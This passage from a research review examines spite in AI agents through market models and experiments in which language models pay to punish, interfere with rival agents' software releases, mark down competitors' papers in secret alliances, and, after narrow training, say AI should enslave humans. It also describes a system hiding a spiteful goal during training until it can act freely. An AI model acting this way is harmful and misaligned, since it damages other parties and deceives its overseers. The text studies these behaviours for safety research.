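The argument that commitment can favour spite rests on mathematical models and simulations, including the two-firm market with its stable value of 1/3. Commitment works only if rivals can at least partly see an agent's objective and respond to it, and if backing down is their best response. None of the experiments with trained agents described here isolates this route. To show that it operates, an experiment would have to train agents in the same game with visible and with hidden objectives, and find more spite when the objectives are visible.

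The argument that spite can guide an agent to high scores is simpler. If an agent's score depends on beating the agents it interacts with, lowering their payoffs raises its score. The mathematics of relative payoff supports this, but the extra fines in Wang and colleagues' experiment are at most suggestive evidence for it.

Selection for harmful behaviour also doesn't guarantee a spiteful objective. A program that always produces 6 does as well in a two-firm ranking as one whose objective is to make its rival lose. Macé and colleagues expect training to be more likely to produce objectives based on other agents' preferences when those preferences are easy to observe.

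Human examples include people retaliating at a loss to themselves, as when they reject offers in ultimatum games. A model could therefore encounter spiteful behaviour in its training data, but this doesn't show that copying the behaviour would give the model a lasting preference for causing harm.

The generalisation route could turn a useful threat into excessive punishment. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. In the two-firm market, both firms might produce 3 and earn 18, each ready to produce 6 in every later round if the other ever produces more than 3. While neither firm deviates, neither carries out the threat, so training never penalises the firms for making it too harsh. If one firm later produces 4 by mistake, both could earn nothing from then on.

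Training might also favour a simple desire to punish over a more complicated calculation of when punishment deters. As a possible parallel, Macé and colleagues cite a review of human revenge, which found that people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again, and that they match punishment to the original offence more than to the punishment's effect on future behaviour. This makes it plausible that training could favour such a desire, but the evidence is about people, and the example of the two agents is a thought experiment.

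## Spite learned from human examples

A model that learns by imitating people would keep taking revenge even when it gained nothing, whereas an agent that learned from its own payoffs would stop.

Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. At each point the model gives every possible next word a probability. Its *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. Developers can use the same loss to train a model on records of what people did.

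Suppose a developer uses the records of a manager who runs one of the two firms in the Cournot market. On 100 occasions, the firm was producing 4 when its rival moved up to 5. In 70 cases the manager stayed at 4, which earned the firm 12 and the rival 15. In the other 30 the manager retaliated by producing 6, which earned the firm 6 and the rival 5. If the model gives retaliation a probability of *p*, its average loss is

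−0.3 × ln(*p*) − 0.7 × ln(1 − *p*).

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *p* is 0.3. A model that gave retaliation a probability of only 1%, perhaps after calculating that retaliating loses money, would have a loss of 1.39. Profit doesn't appear in the formula, so training pushes the model to retaliate as often as the manager did.

The model's behavior then depends on how developers turn its probabilities into choices. If it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, it retaliates 30% of the time. If it always takes the most likely action, it never retaliates, but it would always retaliate if the manager had done so in 51 cases instead of 30. Imitation can therefore exaggerate a human habit or remove it.

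Real language models are harder to predict. Developers train them further with ratings and rewards, which can strengthen or weaken what they learned from text. Human writing also both displays and describes spite, so a model that has read about a famous experiment may reproduce the published result without having any general tendency to retaliate.

### How often people pay to harm others

In a money-burning game, a player can pay to destroy part of another player's earnings. Earlier experiments of this kind found that about 10% to 40% of people behaved spitefully, according to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*. But many of those experiments let people do harm for free, or let them choose only between harming the other player and doing nothing. Some people may have chosen harm because it was the only interesting thing to do.

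The online experiment removed both problems. Its 346 participants first earned points in a short game. Each could then spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by 3 points for every point spent. The partner couldn't respond. Someone with a fixed spite coefficient above a third would have spent all 10 points lowering the partner's score.

About 66% of participants raised their partner's score, 25% left it alone and 8% lowered it. The 8% may be too high, because only 9 of the 29 people who lowered their partner's score confirmed this when the researchers asked what they had done. Another 7 gave a different answer, and 13 gave none.

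The experiment also tested whether spite spreads by example. Before choosing, most participants read a statement, made up by the researchers, that either the majority of earlier participants or the highest scorer had raised, lowered or not changed a partner's score. A control group of 54 read no such statement.

On a scale from −10 (most harm) to 10 (most help), people who read about spite scored about 1.25 lower than those who read about altruism. They scored only 0.36 lower than the control group, with an uncertainty range from 2.2 lower to 1.3 higher, and most of them still helped their partner. Spiteful examples seem to have made people less generous than altruistic examples did, but there is little sign that spiteful examples made people spiteful. Whether the example came from the majority or from the highest scorer made no detectable difference, although the description of the highest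 scorer was a little ambiguous.

People may be more willing to destroy someone's money if they think that person doesn't deserve it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) builds its experiment around this motive. Participants could pay to cut the bonus of someone who had looked up answers with a language model. Each token they spent removed 5 from the target, and nobody gained from it.

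A model that faithfully imitated the people in the online experiment would be generous to most strangers. Any spite it learned would probably appear in the situations where people show it, such as after an insult or an unfair split.

### Punishing unfairness at a loss

Researchers have tested language models in one such situation, the third-party punishment game. One player divides 30 points between themselves and a second player. An observer with 10 points can accept the division or pay to destroy everything the divider kept. If the divider keeps 20, for example, the observer might pay 5 to destroy all 20. The second player receives nothing extra, and the game ends there, so the observer never recovers the cost. Punishing is therefore spiteful toward the divider whenever it costs the observer anything, even if the motive is fairness.

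*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants with 1,017 people in this game. The simulated participants ran on four models from early 2025 or before: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All four punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

People punished more as the split became less fair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models responded less to both changes. Their punishment rate jumped between an equal split and a split of 16 to 14, then stayed high. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive.

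The models behaved more as if they followed a rule that unfairness deserves punishment, which is a common idea in human writing. The jump is hard to explain by a general wish to harm. An observer with a spite coefficient of 0.3 would give up at most 4.5 points to destroy the 15 that a fair divider keeps, and at most 4.8 to destroy 16, so it would treat the two dividers almost alike. Envy doesn't explain the jump either, because an observer with 10 points is behind the divider in both cases.

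The surrounding text also affected how much the models punished. Both people and models punished more when Liu and colleagues asked them to report their feelings during the task, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that most of the models it tested rejected more offers in the ultimatum game after researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the game in their training data.

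Models differ in how often they punish. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 54 people on nearly the same game. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair splits, largely regardless of the cost. The GPT models came close to the human average, although they punished very unfair splits more than people did. Qwen-2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, rarely punished.

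### Whether reasoning removes the habit

If models punish because they imitate people, they might punish less when they first work out what they gain. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering, using four model families and 100 trials of each game. In second-party punishment, the player who suffered from another's selfishness can pay to punish it, while in third-party punishment a bystander can do so.

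| | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 13% | 98% |
| **o1 (reasoning)** | 4% | 59% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning)** | 74% | 81% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 90% | 95% |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 79% | 100% |

The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in both games. Those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less as victims but more as bystanders, and they were also harsher in the ultimatum game. In all four families, the reasoning models cooperated less. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and o1 in 16.

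DeepSeek-R1 punished in every third-party trial, although a selfish player would never punish in these one-shot games. Reasoning therefore doesn't simply make a model maximize its own payoff. GPT-4o rarely punished when it was the victim but nearly always did when it was a bystander, which would be odd if its punishment came from resentment.

### Remembering the experiment

A model may reject a low offer in the ultimatum game because it is averse to unfairness or because it reproduces the human pattern of rejecting low offers. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, separated these possibilities by changing the payoffs. Twelve models that anyone can download responded to offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100. In the normal version, a responder who rejects gets nothing, so rejecting 30 means giving up 30 to take 70 from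 the proposer. In the changed version, a responder who rejects gets 40.

A responder who cares only about points accepts every offer in the normal version and rejects any offer below 40 in the changed one. Offers of 33 and 37 are especially useful for distinguishing this responder from a model that relies on the human pattern. People usually start rejecting offers at around a third of the total, so that model would accept 33 or 37 in the changed version even though rejecting them earns more points.

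Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold in the right place in the changed game. It was also the only one of the twelve with special training in reasoning. It rejected offers of up to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the normal game but had one in the changed game, where it rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Accepting these lost it 7 and 3 points respectively, which suggests that it had retrieved the human threshold instead of working out its own.

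Other models failed in ways that neither explanation covers. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 when it could have had 40. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly every offer in the normal game. A model that rejects an offer of 50 gives up 50 and takes 50 from someone who made a fair offer. The payoffs make this spiteful, but it isn't retaliation for unfairness, and a model that misunderstood the game could easily do it.

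Small changes to a prompt can also greatly change a model's behavior. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often when Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a stable disposition.

### Punishment that misses its target

If models had learned how punishment works among people, they might use it to raise cooperation. Bin Tareaf tested this in a public goods game with four players, who each had 20 points per round. They chose how much to put into a common fund, and each point in the fund returned 0.4 points to every player. They could then spend 1 point to remove 3 from another player.

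The median model used punishment in 97% of its runs. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions. Among the nine models for which he could make the comparison, final contributions fell significantly in four and rose in none that he reports. The models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. This correlation covers only a few models, but it gives no sign that punishing benefited them later.

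The models' choice of whom to punish may be part of the problem. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied a similar game with Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The option to punish had little effect, and the models directed punishment at players who had contributed.

Punishing a generous player makes little sense under any of the objectives considered so far. Suppose one player contributes all 20 points and the other three contribute 10 each. The fund returns 20 points to everyone, so the generous player ends with 20 and the others with 30. Envy can't explain punishing the player who has least. Self-interest can't either, because the punisher gets 0.4 points from each point the generous player contributes. A player with a fixed spite coefficient would be willing to harm anyone, but would have no reason to single out the generous player.

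Some people punish generous players, and this is more common in some cultures than others, so the models may have learned it from human examples. They may also have been retaliating against contributors who had punished them, or have mixed up who contributed what.

Errors are also the simplest explanation for some costly harm by stronger models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers assigned each player a public promise, then asked the model what it would actually do. They called a broken promise "sabotaging" if it benefited neither the model nor the group, assuming the other players kept their promises. When such an option existed, the models took it 19.3% of the time on average.

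In one of the games, a lake collapses if the players catch more than three fish each on average. If three players have each promised to catch 3 and one catches 4, all three get nothing instead of 3 fish, including the one who broke the promise. The prompt told the model to maximise its own payout, and Shi and colleagues interpret these choices as apparent errors in reasoning about the limit. A player who picked a number from 0 to 5 at random would destroy the lake in this example a third of the time, so a rate of 19.3% across the games isn't by itself evidence of a wish to harm.

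### A test of envy

Most of these games give a model some reason to think its target has behaved badly. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether models would give up points merely to avoid falling behind. Eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, chose among four options that gave points to themselves and to another model.

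Each conversation had three turns. The model first made a choice, then learned whether it was ahead or behind and by roughly how much, and finally saw a choice that the researchers had assigned to the other model. It could change its answer after each piece of news. There were three payoff tables, with 896 conversations for each. In one of the tables, the options were:

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead |
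|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| **B** | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| **D** | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model that chooses B over A gives up 1 point and takes 6 from the other model. This is a spiteful act by its payoffs, and it shows that the model isn't simply maximising its own points. It doesn't show that the model wants the other to lose, because several objectives lead to the same choice:

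| Objective | Best option |
|---|---|
| Get as many points as possible | A |
| Finish ahead by any margin, then get as many points as possible | B |
| Avoid being behind (an envy weight above 1/2, with no guilt) | B |
| Fixed spite coefficient between 1/6 and 2/3 | B |
| Fixed spite coefficient between 2/3 and 3/4 | C |
| Fixed spite coefficient above 3/4, or get the biggest lead | D |

The prompt makes the second objective quite plausible. The task is described as a 100-point evaluation alongside another model, and the model learns in the next turn whether it is leading or trailing. It could reasonably conclude that the evaluators care about rank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explaining why it chose B in another table, called a small lead "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". A model that reasons like this is trying to do what it thinks the task requires.

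The scores in the study also need care. The "self-first" score is meant to measure how much a model puts its own points first, but the printed formula is

(highest own points available − own points chosen) / (highest available − lowest available).

Option A, which gives the model the most points, scores 0, and option D, which gives it the fewest, scores 1, so the score rises as the model gives up points. If the formula is misprinted, the same error appears in the reported results. In the table where B gives 4 points to the model and 2 to the other, the formula gives B a score of 1/8, or 0.125. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report exactly this figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which always chose B there. When they write that self-interest increased from one table to another, the models seem to have given up a larger share of the points available.

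Even that can happen without any change in behaviour, because the lowest number of points differs between tables. A model that chooses B every time scores 0.125 in the first table and 0.167 in the one shown above. For the same reason, its score for focusing on the lead falls from 1 to 0.8. Ramamoorthy and colleagues take this fall as a sign that such models cared less about relative gains.

The table above also doesn't match its description. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call it the "increasing" table and say that options with more points for the model also give it a bigger lead. A model maximizing its points and a model maximizing its lead should then choose alike, and giving up points would look purely destructive. But in the printed table, the lead grows as the model's own points fall. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick as a destructive, envious agent because it chose options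 here that gave both models fewer points, but it could have been maximizing its lead.

The table meant to keep the lead constant contains a better test. Option B gives 4 points to the model and 2 to the other player, while option C gives 1 and −1. A model that chooses C over B gives up 3 points and takes 3 from the other player, but its lead stays at 2. Choosing C improves neither its rank nor its lead, and a model with a fixed spite coefficient would prefer C only if that coefficient were above 1.

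In one conversation with this table, Qwen3-30B switched from option A, which gave it 5 points and the other model 7, to option C after seeing an aggressive move. The switch lowered its own score by 4 points and the other model's by 8. Switching to B would have given it the same lead and lowered its score by only 1. Choosing C despite the larger loss looks more like retaliation than anything the rank explanation predicts, but this is a single conversation.

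A transcript of DeepSeek's reasoning shows how a mistake can produce the same kind of choice. DeepSeek picked an option worth −3 to itself and −4 to the other model, and wrote that this would leave the other model ahead by only 1 point, although −3 is the higher score. It also wrote that the choice would signal that it would not let the other model exploit it, but no turns remained in which a signal could help.

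Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy. Some answers were openly hostile, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash's plan to find and exploit the weaknesses of a model that had outperformed it. These answers show that models can write like an envious person, as one would expect from their training. But a model gives up nothing when it ticks a box or describes a plan, so the questionnaires can't show whether it would accept a loss to harm another.

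Choices between fixed amounts of points may not predict much about behaviour in other settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested three recent models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They estimated each model's preferences from 15 choice tasks, ten established and five new, and used the estimates to predict what it would do in three social dilemmas. The predictions did not hold consistently, although estimates from one dilemma did help to predict choices in the others.

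Their method would have trouble detecting plain spite. It restricts the weight a model places on the other player's payoff to between zero and one, so the weight can't be negative. A separate term for the gap between the players' payoffs can make the other player's gains reduce the model's utility when the model is behind or when it is ahead, but not both. With a fixed spite coefficient, those gains would reduce the model's utility in either position.

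### From bad examples to general hostility

A model might also become hostile after learning from examples that contain no spite. In Nature in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans.

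The same insecure code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. One explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, and not just how to write it. If so, examples of pointless retaliation might teach a model to be a vindictive character, which would harm people in situations the examples never covered.

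The experiment doesn't show that this happens. Its main tests scored the model's written answers to questions. The model had no payoff to lose by writing something hostile, so these tests didn't measure whether it would harm others at a loss to itself.

The same distinction matters for work that trains models to show the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, as a March 2026 study did. A Machiavellian person manipulates others for personal gain, which is selfish harm. A callous person may not mind hurting others and still be unwilling to give anything up to do it. To test whether either kind of training produces spite, researchers could give the original and retrained models the same money-burning game, with no ranking and no unfair split to avenge, and see whether the retrained model gives up more to take points from a stranger.

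## Telling a spiteful objective from a by-product, and training against each

Suppose two firms have each been producing 6 and earning nothing. Both may have a spite coefficient of 1, or both may be copying whichever firm earned more. If one slips to 5, it returns to 6 in the next round either way. A spiteful firm returns because 6 gives it the biggest lead over its rival, and a copying firm returns because its rival earned more. Watching them for longer won't show which kind they are, so an observer has to change the situation in a way that matters to only one kind of firm.

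### Tests that separate the explanations

The table compares a firm with a spite coefficient of 1, a firm that copies the top earner, and a firm that harms its rival only to deter it.

| Change | Spite coefficient of 1 | Copies the top earner | Harms to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart at 4 and hide the rival's output and profit | Moves to 6 | Stays near 4 | Can't tell when to punish |
| Switch off learning and raise demand | Moves to its new best output | Keeps its old output | Keeps punishing by its old rule |
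| Remove future rounds and onlookers | Keeps harming | No change | Stops |
| Compare firms across many markets | No change | Moves towards 4 | No change |
| Raise the price of harm | Stops when the price exceeds α | Continues while harm leaves it ahead | Stops when the cost exceeds the later gain |

Hiding the rival's profit helps tell an imitator from a spiteful firm only if both restart from a different output. An imitator already producing 6 has nothing to copy when it can't see its rival's profit, so it keeps producing 6, as the spiteful firm does. If both restart from 4, the imitator stays there, while the spiteful firm moves to 6, provided it knows how the market works, because 6 is its best output whatever the rival does.

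Suppose learning is switched off and demand rises, so that the profit per unit is 16 minus total output, while the rival still produces 6. A firm with α = 1 produces 8, and a selfish one produces 5. An imitator that can no longer copy stays at 6. So does a program that learned to produce 6 as a habit, even if its training rewarded it for its rival's losses. To test a language model without learning, researchers must also start a new conversation, because the model adapts to earlier text in a conversation even when its weights are fixed.

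Several experiments have tested how agents act when no later rounds remain, though mostly to study cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games in which each player gains by defecting in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

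The same comparison would work for harm. If an agent stops harming others in the last round, it was probably trying to influence what they did next. If it continues, it may value the harm, or it may not have accounted for the game ending. Affonso raises the second possibility for the models that kept cooperating.

Asking the agent about the payoffs would reveal some mistakes, but a correct answer doesn't show its motive. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the models Fable and Opus always identified which action gave them the higher payoff. Yet when helping the group lowered the payoff they had been told to maximise, Fable still helped in 98% of decisions and Opus in 46%.

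Onlookers matter because an agent may act spitefully to build a reputation for toughness. Hammond and colleagues suggest tests that tempt an agent to misbehave while implying that nobody is monitoring it. These tests work only if the agent doesn't suspect it is being tested.

Researchers can also study how agents act when they have no shared history. Small language models in Teo's public goods game already punished high contributors more in the first round, so they weren't retaliating for earlier punishments. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, targeted low contributors instead.

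Enlarging the comparison group changes whom an imitator copies. An imitator that has moved to 5 goes back to 4 once it sees that firms producing 4 in other markets earn more, while a firm that wants its own rival to lose stays at 5. But a firm that wants to beat the average of all the others would also become less aggressive, because its rival's profit now has less weight in that average. With ten firms in five markets, that weight is only one ninth. This test therefore shows whether the harm depends on a comparison, but not whether the comparison is in the agent's objective or in its learning rule.

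### Estimating the spite coefficient

Varying how much reward an agent must give up per unit of harm also measures how spitefully it acts. An agent with spite coefficient α gains by giving up *c* of its own reward to remove *b* from another agent's whenever α*b* is greater than *c*. If it gives up 1 to remove 5, it acts as if α is at least 0.2. If it refuses to give up 1 to remove 3, it acts as if α is at most a third.

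Real choices are less consistent than this, so researchers usually assume that an agent is more likely to choose an option the more it prefers it. A common formula is

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(α*b* − *c*))),

where *s* measures how consistently the agent follows its preferences. When *s* is zero, it harms half the time at any price. Otherwise, it harms half the time when *c* equals α*b*. Suppose an agent can remove 5 points and does so in 90% of trials when this costs it 0.5, 50% when it costs 1.5 and 10% when it costs 2.5. Its α is then about 1.5/5, or 0.3. Abels and colleagues likewise estimate a model's preferences separately from its decision errors.

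*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) warns that testing too few games, or too few formulas for what people might value, can also distort the estimates. It draws the payoffs of its two-option games at random from 625 possible combinations and compares 526 formulas.

Letting an agent choose how much harm to do can separate spite from envy. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, participants had 40 tokens and could spend up to 20 of them to reduce a target's 100 tokens, with each token spent removing 5. Someone with a fixed spite weight α above 0.2 would spend all 20 and leave the target with nothing. Someone who only dislikes being behind would stop at 15, when both have 25 left.

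Retaliation can also look like a high α. Li and Shirado let models spend 6 points to remove 30 from a partner who had not returned their generosity. A model that accepts this deal acts as if α is at least 0.2, but it has just given away 50 points and now has 50 to its partner's 200. A useful control would offer the same deal after both players had been generous and each had 150, because a model that still accepted would not be retaliating or trying to catch up.

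Rank can have the same effect. In one of Ramamoorthy and colleagues' tables, a model can take 5 points while the other model gets 7, or take 4 while the other gets 2. Choosing the second option costs the model 1 point and the other model 5, but it also moves the model from second place to first. Adding 10 points to either player's score in both options would leave the price of harm unchanged and remove this incentive:

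| Options (own points, other's points) | Fixed α above 0.2 | Strong envy | Only wants to finish ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) or (4, 2) | Harms | Harms | Harms |
| (15, 7) or (14, 2) | Harms | Doesn't harm | Doesn't harm |
| (5, 17) or (4, 12) | Harms | Harms | Doesn't harm |

An agent that expects an attack may also seem spiteful. Suppose it gives up 1 point to remove 5 from a rival who would otherwise have used them to take 3 from it. The agent gains 2 points overall, so the harm is selfish. Deterrence can also look like spite. A firm that punishes a rival's output of 4 by producing 6 earns 12 instead of 16 and cuts the rival's profit from 16 to 8. Judged on that round alone, the firm has an α of at least 0.5, even if it expects to recover the loss later. To rule out both explanations, the experimenter has to make sure that the target can't respond.

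Sometimes the instructions specify the spite coefficient, α. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) gave two copies of the same language model a deadline by which each had to finish its own software release. Each copy could cancel or restart the other's work. One version of the prompt said that an agent's reward was its own score, and another said that it was 50 plus half the difference between its score and the other agent's. The second reward gives the two scores equal and opposite weights, so its α is 1.

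When the prompt listed interference as an option without stating its effect, none of the three models interfered in any of 52 episodes under the own-score reward. Under the relative reward, GLM-5 interfered in 6 episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 and DeepSeek V3.2 in 3, although only Sonnet's increase was statistically clear. When the prompt also stated the effect, the counts under the relative reward rose to 18, 52 and 48 respectively, compared with 0, 3 and 6 under the own-score reward. In most cases, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its relative standing in its reasoning.

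Most of this harm disappeared when the comparison was removed, so it is weak evidence of what the models would do of their own accord. Judged by the agents' own scores, it may not have been spiteful either, because agents that started behind never finished their releases, whether or not they interfered. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 episodes, although Kanchi notes that Opus may have recognised the test.

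### Whether the difference matters

A firm loses the same profit whether its rival produces 6 units out of spite or by copying. One view is therefore that only behaviour matters, because payoffs can be measured while an objective always has to be inferred, and because a developer who stops the harm has solved the problem whatever caused it.

The opposing view is that an objective carries over to new situations and resists later training, while a by-product disappears when the comparison that caused it is removed. Macé and colleagues focus on spiteful preferences because they expect preferences to last longer than other features of an agent's behaviour, since agents generally try to preserve what they value.

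They describe one way this could happen. Early in training, a system picks up rough motives, such as harming others in certain situations. Some of these become a stable goal. By then the system understands its training well enough to behave as its developers want until it can act freely. Penalising spite at this stage would change how the system behaves in training without changing its goal, so developers would have to act earlier.

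A system's final goal may depend mainly on what training rewards and which goals are easiest to learn, and less on the order of events in training. If so, developers could reduce spite by changing the reward, provided the system doesn't learn to deceive them. Macé and colleagues don't know whether this is the case, and they aren't confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong.

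Judging agents only by their behaviour can miss a spiteful objective in an agent that hasn't yet had a chance to do harm at little loss to itself. If a selfish firm and a firm with α = 0.2 can only change output by whole units, both stay at 4 because moving to 5 would lose them too much profit, so their records are identical. But if each could pay 1 to reduce its rival's profit by 10, only the spiteful firm would do it. Someone who cares only about behaviour can fairly reply that the developer should have run such a test, but the developer would have to suspect a spiteful objective to know it was worth running.

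An agent that learned to punish and keeps punishing after it stops being profitable is a difficult case for the opposing view. Suppose a firm's rival used to back down when punished but now produces 4 whatever happens. From experience, the firm values punishing at 18 per round and tolerating the rival at 16, but punishing now earns it only 12. If each new result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 12, the estimate falls below 16 after four punishments, and the firm stops. A firm with α = 1 would continue, because its objective gives punishing a value of 12 − 8 = 4 and tolerating the rival a value of 16 − 16 = 0.

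But if the developer had switched off learning before the rival changed, the first firm would never stop punishing either, even though it doesn't value the rival's loss. Persistence is therefore evidence of a spiteful objective only if the agent could have learned that punishing is no longer profitable.

Even a habit that can change may last a long time. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that learn from experience how often to put a task ahead of a rule of conduct. In the model, the more experience an agent has, the more later training it takes to reverse what it learned, though this effect is weaker if the agent's memory is limited.

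The same arithmetic applies to punishment. Suppose an agent's rate of punishing equals the fraction of past occasions on which punishing benefited it. If punishing helped on 80 of 100 occasions, 60 failures in a row lower the rate to 50%. If it helped on 800 of 1,000, that takes 600 failures. An agent that remembers only its last 100 occasions needs about 38. A by-product can therefore resist training even when no objective calls for it. Memory again affected the outcome when Brennan and colleagues ran experiments with small neural networks, but they don't claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

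Agents also sometimes do harm when the payoffs give them little reason to. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference at which 50 language-model agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's. Ten of the agents belonged to two secret alliances of five. Marking down a competitor's paper carried a 1% risk of an audit and suspension. When alliance members aimed to maximise their alliance's total acceptances, those run on a DeepSeek model marked papers down 75% of the times they could, compared with 12% for other reviewers.

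An alliance member has some reason to mark papers down, because the place this frees may go to any of five authors instead of one. But members still marked papers down 39% of the time, compared with 12% for others, when Li and colleagues told them to count only their own papers. With a Qwen model, the figures were 26% and 15%. A program that maximised its own acceptances showed no such gap.

Being in an alliance was enough to make these models more hostile. The two instructions applied in separate runs, so this doesn't show that a habit outlasted its reward. The hostility also isn't clearly spite, because rejecting a competitor's paper may help the reviewer a little and the expected penalty was small. The models may have learned hostility to outsiders from human writing, in which case removing the payoff would not remove what makes them hostile.

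An estimate of α and a record of past behaviour are useful mainly for predicting what an agent will do next. The distinction between a spiteful objective and a by-product matters most when a developer has to choose a remedy. If the agent learned spite as a habit from examples, changing the reward may not remove it. Changing the examples may also fail if the agent is still rewarded for winning.

### Matching remedies to causes

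All of these remedies except replacing copying come from Macé and colleagues. Replacing copying follows from the difference between imitators and agents that learn from their own payoffs.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Developers rank agents that can harm one another | Score each agent on its absolute performance |
| Agents copy the top earner | Have agents learn from their own payoffs |
| Agents can win only if others lose | Use other tasks that teach the same skills |
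| Rivals back down when an agent is known to be spiteful | Use fewer games in which backing down is the best response |
| People demonstrate pointless revenge | Filter the demonstrations or instruct the people giving them |
| Training never triggers an excessive punishment | Search for situations that trigger it and penalise it |

A reward for helping others could counteract several of these causes at once.

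Kanchi's is the closest test of absolute scoring with language models. Interference fell to zero or nearly zero, but Kanchi changed only the prompt, not the training. Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether the effects of training on relative performance persist after further training on other tasks.

Removing an incentive may also work better on an agent that calculates its payoff than on a language model. In Li and colleagues' simulations, payoff-maximising agents marked down competitors' papers 10% of the time when every author had the same submission limit, and 61% of the time when the limit depended on an author's past scores. Tying the limit to past scores raised the rate from 12% to 20% for DeepSeek agents outside alliances, and slightly lowered it for Qwen agents. Equal limits would therefore prevent most of the harm from the payoff-maximising agents but little of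 the harm from the language models.

Absolute scoring also doesn't help if spite raises an agent's own score by making rivals back down, as it does in the two-firm market when firms can see each other's objectives. In that case, developers would have to change the game as well as the scoring.

In simulations such as Vriend's, firms that learned from their own profits instead of copying other firms avoided the competitive outcome. But the language models that Piche and colleagues trained on their own payoffs became greedy, so replacing copying can remove spite and still leave selfish harm.

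Two proposed remedies for spite, using fewer zero-sum tasks and filtering demonstrations, are largely untested. Macé and colleagues would exempt zero-sum tasks that serve a safety purpose, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge who is right.

A developer who filters the training records must decide which retaliation to keep. The manager in the earlier example retaliated on 30 of 100 occasions. If the developer deletes all 30 records, a faithful imitator will never retaliate, and a rival that notices can safely raise its output. If retaliation made the rival back down on 10 of the 30 occasions, the developer could delete only the other 20 records. That would leave 10 retaliations in 80 records, so the imitator would retaliate 12.5% of the time. It still might not learn when retaliation works unless the records show what made those 10 occasions different.

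Prosocial rewards have the clearest results, and show that a remedy can go too far. If two firms each value the other's profit as much as their own, each produces 3 and earns 18. But if one such firm meets a selfish rival, it produces nothing while the rival produces 6 and earns 36. This outcome maximises their total profit, so the generous firm has no reason to change.

Piche and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained to maximise both players' total reward averaged 49.9 with one another, almost the maximum of 50, but greedy agents easily exploited them. In a game where two players divided hats, books and balls, players programmed always to cooperate earned 68 against greedy opponents, who earned 142. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which rewards help and punishes harm, earned 82 to their opponents' 86.5. Prompting a model to reciprocate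 worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not reliably produce cooperation in the two sharing games.

### Whether less spiteful agents are easier to exploit

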